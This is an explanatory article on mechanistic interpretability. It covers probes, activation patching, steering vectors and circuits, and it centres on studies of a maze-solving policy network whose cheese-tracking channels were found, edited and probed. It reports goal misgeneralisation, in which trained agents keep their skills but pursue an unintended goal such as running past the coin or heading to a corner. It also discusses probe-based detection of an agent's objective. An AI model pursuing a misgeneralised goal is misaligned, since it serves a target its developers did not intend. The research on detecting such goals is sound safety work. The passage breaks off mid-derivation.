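# Locating goals inside neural networks: layer and channel scores, and automated discovery of the circuits that carry an objective

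## What channels, probes, patching and circuits are

Researchers who look for goals inside neural networks want to know which parts of a trained network make it head for one outcome rather than another. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure sets automatically. Developers choose the procedure, but they don't choose what the finished weights compute and usually don't know what it is. The search for goals is part of mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by examining its internal computation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes two approaches. Some researchers split a network into parts and then try to find out what each part does, while others start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. Most work on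 goals takes the second approach. For example, a researcher who suspects that an agent in a maze is seeking the cheese looks for the parts of its network that represent the cheese.

### From an observation to an action

A policy network takes in an observation and outputs a probability for each action the agent can take. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one that steers a mouse through mazes. Its input is a 64-by-64-pixel colour image of the maze, and its output is five probabilities, for moving up, down, left or right, or doing nothing. The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights.

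A layer is one step of the computation. It takes the numbers from the step before, forms weighted sums of them, and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Each resulting number is called an activation. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with every new image. The last layer produces a score for each action, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program picks an action, the mouse moves, and the network receives the next image.

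In a convolutional layer, the activations form grids called channels. Each channel has its own filter, a small set of weights that slides across the image and computes a number at each position. About halfway through, the maze network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations, or 32,768 numbers. The channels keep the layout of the picture, so the upper right of a channel corresponds to the upper right of the maze. If a channel responds to cheese, a researcher can plot it and see a bright spot where the cheese is.

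Language models offer nothing so convenient. Nearly all of them are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers for each token. That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both blocks read the stream and add their result to it. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, slightly simplified, the stream x after layer *l* is

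x(*l*+1) = x(*l*) + Attention(x(*l*)) + MLP(x(*l*) + Attention(x(*l*)))

Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. Researchers can therefore split the model's final answer into contributions from separate blocks. But the stream has no grid to look at, and there is no reason a single coordinate should stand for anything. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a concept may instead lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, so finding it takes some kind of fitting.

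### Goals, and why behaviour leaves them open

In this work, an agent's goal is the outcome its behaviour tends towards, such as reaching the cheese in a maze. The term doesn't imply that the agent has desires. The internal objective is the information inside the network that it uses to choose actions leading to that outcome. Colognese and Jose (2023), in *High level interpretability*, develop this idea from examples of simple machines. A thermostat stores its target temperature as a constant and compares the room's temperature with it. A chess engine contains an evaluation function that directs its search for moves. Likewise, an agent that goes straight to the cheese in a maze it has never seen must be using information about the cheese's location, and that information must be present in the network before the agent reaches the cheese.

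Colognese and Jose admit that this is a weak test for an objective. The agent also needs to know the positions of the walls, which are not part of its goal. So a researcher who finds the cheese's position in the network, and shows that the network uses it, must still show that it serves as a target. If changing the internal record of the cheese's position to another square makes the mouse head for that square, the record is working as a destination, not just as a feature of the map.

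Looking inside the network is useful because different goals can produce the same behaviour throughout training, so watching the agent may not reveal which goal it has learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts the weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. In the video game CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the reward gave the agent no basis for learning one goal rather than the other.

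Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent in a new environment keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish this from a capability failure, in which the agent acts incompetently. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is under two models. One averages over agents that each optimise some reward function, and the other averages over policies that optimise nothing. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when reward is low but the path is more probable under the first model. In a small grid world, the probability of being an agent was 0.9999 for a policy that went to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that had memorised a route. The definition uses only behaviour, so applying it doesn't require knowing what happens inside the network.

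The distinction between capability failures and goal misgeneralisation also matters for repairs. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers agents that plan with a learned model of the world. A better model would probably reduce capability failures, but it could worsen goal misgeneralisation, since the agent would plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

Better behavioural tests narrow down the goals an agent might have. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading right or heading for the wall at the end of each level, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent carried on through it in all 114 trials where it reached the wall. But the critic, the part of the same trained system that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest values just before the wall. The two components had learned different substitutes for the coin.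 Each such test, though, requires someone to think of the rival goal beforehand.

There is also no dependable rule for which goal an agent will pick up. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour beat shape. Brown and Young (2026) ran more extensive experiments in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, and found that shape tended to beat colour. They trained 108 maze agents on one goal object or on two in sequence, then gave each agent a choice between every pair among 24 objects. In 89.73% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often, although nothing in training had required consistent preferences. Values from the first stage of training also survived the second. These regularities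 make it plausible that something stable inside the network underlies the choices, but they don't show where it is.

### Reading a goal and changing it

Two kinds of evidence help locate a goal inside a network. The first comes from a probe, a small model, often just a weighted sum, that a researcher trains to predict some fact from the network's activations, such as which column the cheese is in. The researcher then tests the probe on inputs held out from its training. The probe's accuracy on one layer's activations is that layer's score, and a probe on a single channel gives a channel score. How far these scores can be trusted depends a good deal on the type of probe and the baseline. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

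The second kind comes from interventions, in which we change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. A made-up example shows how much the two kinds can differ. A mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at one end and a lamp at either the same end or the opposite one. The network has two units. Unit A is +2 when the cheese is on the right and −2 when it is on the left. Unit B does the same for the lamp. The score for going right is 0 × A + 1 × B, and the probability of going right is 1/(1 + e^(−score)).

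| Cheese | Lamp | Unit A | Unit B | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | +2 | +2 | 0.88 |
| right | left | +2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| left | right | −2 | +2 | 0.88 |
| left | left | −2 | −2 | 0.12 |

A probe for the cheese is right in all four corridors when it reads unit A and no better than chance when it reads unit B. But A has a weight of zero in the output, and this mouse follows the lamp. Ranking the units by probe score would put A first and could lead someone to conclude wrongly that A carries the mouse's goal.

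Activation patching exposes the mistake. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some activations with those from another input, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of parts S as

effect(S) = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is any number that summarises the output, here the probability of going right. Start with cheese and lamp both on the right. Replacing A's +2 with −2 leaves the probability at 0.88, an effect of zero. Replacing B's +2 with −2 takes it down to 0.12, an effect of 0.76.

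The choice of inputs can still mislead. Suppose the cheese was always under the lamp in training, so only the first and last rows of the table occurred. In those two corridors, unit B also predicts the cheese's position perfectly. If a researcher patches the whole layer at once, from the last corridor into the first, the mouse turns round, which looks like a response to the cheese. To distinguish a response to the cheese from a response to the lamp, the researcher needs to use corridors where the two are in different places and patch one unit at a time.

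Real networks carry information that doesn't help with their task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports experiments with models that judge how two sentences relate. Some were trained on control data in which a linguistic property, such as the tense of the main verb, could not help with the task. Probes recovered the property from these models about as well as from models trained on the ordinary data.

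Resampling is patching with a value taken from an input drawn at random from a chosen set. The set is chosen to test a hypothesis. If unit B matters only because it encodes where the lamp is, then swapping in B's value from any corridor with the lamp at the same end should change nothing. To test the claim that B matters only because it encodes where the cheese is, the draws should come from corridors with the cheese at the same end. On the first corridor in the table, about half of those draws would flip the mouse's preferred direction, so the claim would fail. Mini and colleagues tested their maze network this way, swapping in activations from other mazes with the cheese in the same place or in a different one.

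A researcher can also change activations without using a second input. Clamping sets an activation to a fixed value. With B held at +2, the mouse favours the right wherever the lamp hangs. Steering is the broader term for adding to activations or overwriting them to change what the agent does. In language models, it usually means adding a vector v, multiplied by a strength α, to the residual stream. Researchers often compute v by taking the average activations on one group of inputs and subtracting the average on another. For "lamp on the left" minus "lamp on the right", this gives 0 for unit A and −4 for unit B, and adding that vector in the first corridor sends the mouse left. The same calculation for the cheese gives −4 for A and 0 for B, and adding that vector does not change what the mouse does.

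Interventions can also miss a unit's role. Suppose a third unit, C, is an exact copy of B, and the output uses whichever of the two is larger. With the lamp on the right, patching B alone then has no effect, because C still holds +2. A null result therefore doesn't prove that a unit is unused. Barez and colleagues warn that positive results can mislead too, because a steering vector may shift several features at once or work through a pathway the network does not normally use. The vector then influences the behaviour, but its effect doesn't explain how the behaviour normally arises.

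### From a place to a circuit

Even a well-tested unit is only one step between image and action. Earlier parts of the network have to detect the lamp, and later parts have to turn its position into a move. A circuit is a small set of network parts and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. In the corridor, the circuit runs from the lamp's pixels through unit B to the score for going right.

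The best-known circuit in transformers continues repeated text. After the sequence A B C A B, a model should predict C. Barez and colleagues describe how two attention heads, which are parts of attention blocks that operate separately, do this in a small transformer. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C also holds information about the B before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer searches for a position with that information, finds C, and raises its probability. Neither head could do this alone, and a probe on either one would not show how they work together.

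Researchers test a circuit by disabling it to see whether the behaviour gets worse, and by disabling the rest of the network to see whether the behaviour remains. The second test is the idea behind faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

We can ask three questions about any network said to contain a goal. Can the goal be read at a particular place in the network? Does changing it there change the behaviour in the direction we would expect from the supposed goal? Did someone find the place by hand, or did a procedure find it automatically? The third question has the most to do with scale. A person can look through 128 channels of a maze network in an afternoon, but nobody can do the same for a large language model. Reading is also easier to automate than the rest. A program can train a probe on every layer overnight,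 and in the corridor example it would return unit A.

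## Eleven channels that track the cheese in a maze-solving network

In their 2023 maze study, Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to pinpoint a goal representation in a trained policy network. Several later studies reused their network or methods. The work also started an argument about whether what they had found was a goal.

### Fifteen networks and one maze game

The mazes come from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Each maze lies on a 25-by-25 grid, but many are smaller, and walls fill the rest of the grid. Kruskal's algorithm lays out the corridors without loops, so exactly one shortest path connects any two open squares. That makes behaviour easy to score, because at every square only one move leads towards the cheese. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The network sees the whole maze at each step and has no memory of earlier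 steps.

Langosco and colleagues had trained 15 networks on this game, all with the same 15-layer design. Reaching the cheese ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 mazes. The networks differed only in the size of the top-right region where the cheese could appear during training, which was 1×1 for the first network, 2×2 for the second, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues mostly studied the network trained with a 5×5 region.

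For the network trained with the cheese always in one corner square, going to the corner and going to the cheese earned the same reward, much like reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level in CoinRun. In the 5×5 case, a mouse that only went to the corner region would often have missed the cheese, so the network had to respond to the cheese itself. Yet when the cheese is elsewhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes ignores it and heads for the top right. In a few mazes, it goes to neither the cheese nor the top right.

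### Predicting which way the mouse will go

The interesting mazes have a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the top-right corner separate. Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes, then dropped those without a decision square and those with cheese in the old 5×5 region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be 71.4% accurate.

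They then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, using three distances:

- from the cheese to the top-right square, in a straight line
- from the decision square to the cheese, in steps along the corridors
- from the decision square to the cheese, in a straight line

On held-out mazes it predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. All three weights were negative, so a greater distance made the mouse less likely to get the cheese. Dropping the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%. Dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

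Straight-line distance to the cheese is the surprising factor. A mouse can't walk through walls, so only the number of steps should matter to an agent trying to reach its reward quickly. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby triggers the agent to pursue it. The evidence for this is fairly thin. When they ran the same regression on 13 of the networks, the weight on straight-line distance was zero in three and positive in one, while the other two weights were negative in all 13.

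Mini and colleagues first reported the work in a blog post, where their analysis included a fourth distance whose weight had the opposite sign to the one they expected. After a reader warned that weights on correlated features can be misleading, they repeated the regression on 2,000 random splits of the data and kept only the three distances whose signs never flipped.

So the choice between cheese and corner depends on the layout of the maze. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, each of which gains influence in particular situations. They had expected this from shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent a collection of such context-dependent goals. But a regression on behaviour can't show where in the network the cheese goal is.

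### Finding the channels by eye

The group looked at the 128 channels about halfway through the network, after eight of the convolutional layers. They built a maze editor and a display that redrew the activations whenever they changed the maze. Peli Grietzer, a member of the group, noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. When the cheese moved left, the positive patch moved left too. Setting the whole channel to zero made the mouse seek cheese slightly less and had no other visible effect.

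They looked through all 128 channels and found eleven that followed the cheese in this way: 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. They chose these channels by eye, based on whether they could see the patch move, without training a probe or setting a numerical threshold.

This method only finds channels that look like a map with the cheese marked on it, so it can miss information about the cheese that is stored in other ways. Trim and Grayston (2024) later examined the same network in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In an early layer, they found channels that lit up near the mouse, but none that lit up only at the cheese. That layer must still have contained the cheese's position, since later layers have no other source for it. When they grouped the positions in the first layer by their values across all 64 channels, some groups did correspond to cheese,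 so the information was there but spread over several channels. At channel 55's layer, the same grouping method gave results they could not interpret.

### Swapping in activations from other mazes

Resampling replaces the eleven channels' activations with those from another maze. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's position, this should redirect the mouse when the cheese is elsewhere in the second maze and make no difference when it is in the same place. Mini and colleagues tested this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at a decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere and in 11% when it was in the same place.

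The 11% would be zero if the channels carried only the cheese's position, so they also carry other information about the maze. The 40% is harder to judge because there is no figure for how often moving the real cheese changes the most likely action. Moving it wouldn't always change that action either, since the mouse often heads for the corner regardless and two cheese positions can be along the same corridor.

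In a second test, the group replaced the eleven channels and measured the average change in action probabilities over all open squares in 30 mazes. As a control, they replaced eleven other channels picked at random and measured the same change.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

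As predicted, the location of the cheese made a difference when the eleven channels were replaced, and hardly any when other channels were. But even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the eleven disturbed behaviour more than replacing random channels did. Mini and colleagues admit that the result is weaker than their hypothesis implied. They suspect they picked channels that strongly influence behaviour in general. Averaging over every square may also hide the effect, since a few large changes at important forks have little effect on an average that includes hundreds of squares where the choice of move matters little.

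### Redirecting the mouse with one number

Resampling uses activations that the network produced itself, but the group also set one by hand. They chose one position in channel 55, set it to +5.5 at every step, and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. Channel 55 normally has a value of about 0.6 at the real cheese, so this was a very large edit. In many mazes, the mouse then walked to the area that matched the edited position and ignored the actual cheese.

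The edit didn't work for every square, and squares near the route from the start to the top-right corner were easier to target than squares far from it. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed in the comments on the original post that in the largest mazes, editing about eleven activations would succeed half the time for the top left and about 14% of the time for the bottom right.

To measure the effect properly, Mini and colleagues used what they call the normalised path probability. Take the shortest path from the start to a target square, with *n* steps, and let p₁, p₂, …, pₙ be the probabilities that the network gives to the correct move at each step. Then

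P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/*n*)

Taking the *n*th root stops long paths from scoring worse just for being long. If every correct move has probability 0.8, P is 0.8 for a path of any length. The group removed the cheese from each maze, made every open square the target in turn, and averaged the results. In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, each with a smaller value of +1.0, gave 0.695.

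These are roughly probabilities per step, not success rates for whole paths. At 0.647 per step, the mouse has about a 1.3% chance of walking a ten-step path without a wrong move or pause. Using all eleven channels raises the per-step figure to 0.695, which roughly doubles that chance to about 2.6%. The mouse can recover from a wrong move, so it may still arrive more often than that.

Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Changing the picture affects every layer, including any channel or combination of channels that responds to cheese. The edits change at most eleven numbers in one layer, while the other 117 channels still hold the values for a maze without cheese. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms they did not find.

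They are probably right, but the gap could also arise because the network doesn't normally produce a single spike of +5.5, and later layers may respond to it less well than to a natural patch of activations. One could test this by placing cheese on the target square, recording the eleven channels, and pasting those recordings into the run without cheese. If the mouse then did as well as with real cheese, the eleven channels would be enough and the handmade edit would explain the gap. Any remaining gap would be due to mechanisms outside the eleven channels.

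### Vectors for the cheese and the corner

Before finding channel 55, the group had changed the mouse's behaviour with a cruder method that altered the whole layer. With the mouse on its starting square, they recorded the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze, and called the difference the cheese vector. They subtracted this fixed vector from the activations at every step. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. Adding the vector had no effect.

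Subtracting the cheese vector seems to hide the cheese from the network. In many mazes, though not all, the mouse then moved just as it did when there was no cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of where it had been in the first maze. If the vector had carried a general attraction to cheese, its effect shouldn't have depended on position, and adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly.

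Alex Turner then made a similar vector for the corner, using recordings from an ordinary maze and from the same maze with a corridor opened to the extreme top right. Adding the difference drew the mouse to the corner, even in some mazes where it would otherwise have stopped short. Subtracting it did not keep the mouse away, and Turner could not explain why. When Turner combined the two vectors, the mouse ignored the cheese and went to the corner more reliably. Turner also found that the cheese vector worked on the other networks trained by Langosco and colleagues, though the result for the 2×2 network was ambiguous. The network trained with a single cheese square never goes out of its way for cheese, so there was nothing to suppress.

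### Channels for up, right, down and left

The network still has to turn the position of the cheese into a move. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, a follow-up from July 2023, started from the other end of the network, with the last convolutional layer. Only a few fully connected layers come after it, and they combine all the activations into scores for the actions.

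The follow-up compared activations on two mazes that differed by a single wall, and on rotated copies of them. The mouse had to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. The comparison identified channel 121, whose activations added up to more than 35 when the path to the cheese led up and to less than 11 otherwise. Channel 73 corresponded to going right, 112 to left and 123 to down, but the follow-up checked only channels 121 and 73 on large sets of random mazes.

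The next test used 2,000 mazes in which the mouse was on a decision square and channel 121 had a total above 30. The cheese was in the 5×5 training region in 1,000 of these mazes and elsewhere in the other 1,000.

| | Cheese in the training region | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The way to the cheese was up | 99.5% | 39.1% |
| The mouse's likeliest move was up | 99.7% | 95.1% |

When the cheese is in the training region, channel 121 looks like a nearly perfect signal that the cheese is up. When the cheese was elsewhere, up was more often the way to the corner, and the mouse still went up. A researcher who studied only mazes like those in training would have mislabeled this channel, just as one who saw only corridors with the cheese under the lamp would misread unit B in the earlier example.

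To check that the channel influences behaviour, the follow-up set it to zero in 1,000 smaller mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40%. This confirms that channel 121 pushes the mouse upwards, but the test is an easy one, since weakening any upward push should help when the cheese is at the bottom. Repeating the test with the cheese at the top, where zeroing the channel should lower the success rate, would show how much the mouse relies on the channel.

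The results suggest that the misgeneralisation arises in the earlier layers, where the network works out which direction to favour. The final layers respond to a high total in channel 121 in the same way wherever the cheese is, but what makes the total high depends on the cheese's location. The follow-up proposes that many such channels each push the network towards a move and that the last layers add up the pushes. The mouse would then go to the corner when the channels that respond to the corner route outweigh those that respond to the cheese route. Decision squares tend to be closer to both destinations when the cheese is in the training region, and the comparison between cheese locations doesn't correct for this.

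The pull towards the corner doesn't seem to be just a habit of moving up. Trim and Grayston found that in one maze without cheese, the network gave more than 80% probability to going up. But in a maze where the mouse could go up or turn left to get closer to the goal, the network gave 96% to turning left. Each figure comes from a single maze, so this evidence is mainly illustrative.

Nobody in these studies traced how a patch of activations in channel 55 turns into a high total in channel 121. Mini and colleagues write that they identified circuits, but in the original post they say they don't yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses the cheese channels.

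### Is channel 55 a belief or a desire?

One reader of the original post by Mini and colleagues asked why they treated channel 55 as part of the network's motivation to seek cheese, since it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, the agent's representation of the maze should change first. On this reading, the +5.5 edit creates a false belief about the cheese's location and leaves the desire for cheese, which is encoded elsewhere, unchanged.

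Grietzer replied that the channels aren't interchangeable records of one fact. Editing channel 88 had much the same effect as editing channel 55, but edits to channel 42 affected only certain parts of the maze. Grietzer suggested that each channel enables a slightly different computation, which favours going to the cheese under slightly different conditions.

Turner replied that "motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a target, where the target follows the cheese if there is any. Any motivation must consist of simpler operations that are not themselves motivations, so a component that only marks the cheese's position can still be part of a motivation.

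The reader accepted that motivations are made of simpler parts but thought the distinction still mattered for control. In a maze, an agent with a false belief about where the cheese is will predictably walk to the wrong square. If an agent can make complicated plans, we may not be able to reliably work out which false belief would produce the behaviour we want, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. We would then want to edit the agent's values instead, if it has a separate part that holds them. Turner agreed, and said the main attraction of the work was understanding how learned motivations are built.

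The evidence from this network mostly favours the belief reading of channel 55. The edited mouse ignores some target squares just as the normal mouse ignores some cheese, which suggests that the edit supplies a location and later layers determine whether the mouse goes there. Applying the cheese vector makes the mouse act as if it cannot see the cheese. The network's design also supports the belief reading. Halfway through the network, each activation can depend only on a limited area of the picture around it, so if the mouse is far from the cheese, the patch in channel 55 cannot reflect where the mouse is. Yet the regression shows that the mouse's choice depends on its distance from the cheese, so that choice must be determined in later layers. *Exploring shard-like behavior*, a 2024 study of a maze-solving agent, reports that every layer encodes the presence of cheese but that cheese affects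 behaviour only within a certain area around it, so an agent can evidently register cheese without pursuing it.

Channel 55 is still relevant to the goal, because the cheese's position is part of the internal objective. But researchers have not found the part of that objective that makes cheese worth approaching, and this maze is a poor place to look for it because cheese is never worth avoiding there.

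A better experiment would train an agent in mazes with two objects, cheese and a gem, and a coloured border showing which one earns a reward and which one earns a penalty. The agent would have to keep track of both objects but approach only one. If a channel followed the cheese whenever cheese was rewarded, the two readings would predict different activity in that channel when the border showed that cheese was penalised.

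| With cheese now penalised | If the channel holds a belief about the cheese | If the channel holds the current target |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the channel's peak? | At the cheese | At the gem |
| What happens after an edit puts the peak on an empty square? | The mouse avoids that square | The mouse heads for that square |

The edit in the second row distinguishes the two readings because it has opposite effects under them. Mini and colleagues could not run this test because their network had encountered only one kind of object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* extends their approach to an agent with several targets, which is closer to the setting the test needs.

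## Scoring each layer and channel for information about the goal

Mini and colleagues found their eleven channels by looking at plots. Colognese and Jose wanted an automated measurement instead. In *High level interpretability* (September 2023), they trained probes at many depths of the same kind of maze network and compared how well the activations revealed the positions of different objects.

### What should be readable, and where

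Colognese and Jose assume that every agent has some internal mechanism for selecting actions, which could be an explicit search through possible actions, a collection of rules of thumb, or a mixture. They define the agent's internal objective as the criterion this mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to the target outcome. For any such mechanism, the criterion has to contain information about the target, and the mechanism has to use that information.

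Some of this information, such as the location of the cheese, changes from one situation to the next, and Colognese and Jose call it runtime information. Other information, such as what cheese looks like, stays the same in every maze. The network can store that in its weights, where a probe that reads activations may never detect it. Their method therefore looks for runtime information.

They had no way to find the action-selection mechanism, so they assumed that a network handles perception in its early layers and chooses actions in the middle or late ones. If so, the target's location should still be readable late in the network, while the locations of irrelevant objects should become harder to read. This expectation is reasonable but doesn't follow from the definition, because a network need not discard information it doesn't use. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* had already found language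 models that kept information about a property they didn't need.

### Two ways to probe a grid

Monte MacDiarmid, one of the researchers on the earlier maze study, supplied two kinds of linear probe, which use only weighted sums of activations.

The full-image probe takes all the activations in one or more channels as a single long list and predicts a coordinate, such as the cheese's column. Its score is the coefficient of determination:

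R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average coordinate scores 0. The score can be negative on held-out mazes, where the probe's predictions may be worse than that constant guess.

The convolutional probe reads the value of each channel at one grid position and predicts whether the object is there, using the same weights at every position. Its score is its average accuracy, for which Colognese and Jose give a baseline of 0.5. That baseline implies that they balanced the positions with and without the object. Without balancing, a probe that always predicted "no" on a 16-by-16 grid with one cheese would be right at 255 of 256 positions, or 99.6% of the time.

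The two probes fail in different ways. At the layer where Mini and colleagues worked, a full-image probe has 32,768 weights, and a typical dataset for these experiments had 1,500 mazes, so the probe can fit the training mazes perfectly and still do badly on new ones. A convolutional probe at the same layer has only 128 weights and gets up to 256 examples from each maze, so it is much less able to memorise the training data. But it can locate the cheese only if the network encodes the cheese at the matching position in the grid.

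### The cheese's location in three networks

The first experiment compared three networks with the same architecture. Langosco and colleagues had trained two of them:

- The cheese network had trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 region. It reaches the cheese fairly consistently in mazes of up to 25×25 squares.
- The top-right network had trained with cheese in a single corner square. It goes to the corner and ignores the cheese.
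- The untrained network had random weights.

These are the two extremes of the series of 15 networks, so their goals are clearer than the 5×5 network's. Colognese and Jose trained both kinds of probe on most of the convolutional layers and plotted the scores by depth. They predicted that the cheese's location would be easier to read from the later layers of the cheese network than from those of the other two networks, and they found this in both the middle and later layers.

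The top-right network controls for the possibility that training improves the detection of every object, which a comparison with the untrained network alone could not rule out. It learned the same game with the same reward as the cheese network, but did not need to locate the cheese. Its lower scores suggest that the cheese's position stays readable in a network that needs that position to act.

The convolutional scores were higher in the early and middle layers than in the late ones. Colognese and Jose think that early layers detect simple features such as paths, middle layers locate objects, and late layers represent something closer to "go left". The July 2023 follow-up, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, supports this account. In channel 121, the late channel that pushes the mouse upwards, high values occur only around the mouse. A convolutional probe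 reading the cheese's square in that channel would detect nothing, even though the channel's total depends on which way the cheese lies. So a falling convolutional score doesn't prove that the network has lost the information. Colognese and Jose suggest that full-image probes, which can add up a whole grid, may be better at reading such channels, but they did not analyse those results closely. Even a perfect reading of "go up" would give only the direction of the next step, which is the same for many cheese positions.

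Convolutional probes scored above 0.5 even on the untrained network. This is partly because a filter with random weights usually gives a different value for a patch of the picture containing cheese than for a patch of wall or floor. With enough random filters, some weighted sum of their outputs will pick out the cheese.

The rest of the reason is the network's residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, as in a transformer. With random weights, each convolution inside a block scrambles the picture a little more. The addition then brings back the block's less scrambled input, so the plotted scores spike at the layers where the addition happens. A researcher who chose the highest-scoring layers on such a plot would be choosing them partly because of where the residual connections are.

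### Cheese, mouse and red gem

The second experiment used the cheese network in mazes that contained both a cheese and a red gem, each placed at random. To reach the cheese, the network needs information about the positions of the cheese and the mouse, but not the gem. Colognese and Jose predicted and found high scores for the cheese and the mouse in the middle and late layers, and low scores for the gem.

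Comparing the raw scores for cheese and gem isn't quite fair, because the gem was already harder to read from the input. Colognese and Jose therefore compared the gem's scores across all three networks. The cheese network held about as much readable information about the gem as the untrained network, for which the gem is equally hard to see. The researchers also point out that the mouse was even harder to read from the input than the gem, yet it was easy to read from the later layers. An object that is hard to read from the input can apparently become easy to read in later layers if the network has a use for it.

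The mouse's high score may still be misleading. The mouse started at the bottom left of each maze. If all the recordings came from the start of an episode, its position varied only with the size of the maze, and a probe could have located it by finding the corner where the walls begin. Recording the activations with the mouse at random squares would show whether this explains the score.

The gem's low score is also limited evidence. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), which summarises the consensus on probing, a negative result shows only that a linear probe can't extract the property at that point in the network. The network could still encode the gem's position there in another form. Without using probes, a researcher can test whether that position matters by moving only the gem and counting how often the mouse's move changes. Repeating the measurements on a network trained to seek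 the gem would be more informative. The gem's score should then rise and the cheese's should fall. Colognese and Jose mention networks trained on other objects as future work.

### From scores to a predicted goal

They then turned the experiment into a simple procedure for detecting an objective:

1. Place the agent in a maze, let it take one action, and record the image and the activations. Reset and repeat 1,500 times.
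2. List the objects that might be the agent's goal and note where each one is in every image.
3. Train probes to predict each object's location from the activations.
4. Compare the scores in the middle and late layers. If the gem scores higher than the cheese, predict that the agent is after the gem and shut it down.

The procedure gives the right answer on the cheese network, but this illustrates the method rather than testing it. It reuses the scores from the second experiment, on one network whose goal was already known, so there is no error rate to report. Colognese and Jose don't expect the method to work reliably on more advanced agents, and they describe several of its failures.

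The procedure tests only the candidate goals it is given. If the agent's goal is not among them, one of the listed objects will still score highest. For example, neither cheese nor gem is the top-right network's goal, but comparing the two would still rank one first. A sensible fix would be to require the top score to exceed the same object's score in untrained networks, and to return "none of these" otherwise.

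These scores also can't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it. A mouse that runs away from cheese needs to know where the cheese is just as much as a mouse that runs towards it, so the networks controlling the two mice could produce the same scores. Telling them apart requires watching the agent, or editing the cheese's location as recorded in the network and seeing which way the agent goes.

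The third failure is the most serious because it concerns a goal that these networks are known to have. Colognese and Jose tried to detect "go to the top-right" by probing for the location of the corner. All the models tracked it, probably because the corner's location follows from the outline of the maze, which every network receives as input. In mazes of a single size the corner never moves, so a probe could predict its location without using any activations. The method tests whether activations track an object as it moves, but this goal is a fixed place. The procedure would therefore miss the misgeneralised goal, which is where it is most needed.

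### Why a probe score is not mutual information

Colognese and Jose originally described probe scores as a proxy for mutual information. After a reader objected that this could not be right, they added a correction to the post. The mistake is easy to make, and it affects how one should read a plot of scores by depth.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For activations X and a goal location Y,

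I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the location beforehand and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty left after seeing X. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in any of 256 cells. The uncertainty is then 8 bits. The image shows exactly where the cheese is, so no uncertainty remains and the image carries all 8 bits.

The data processing inequality states that no computation on X can increase this quantity. For any function t,

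I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

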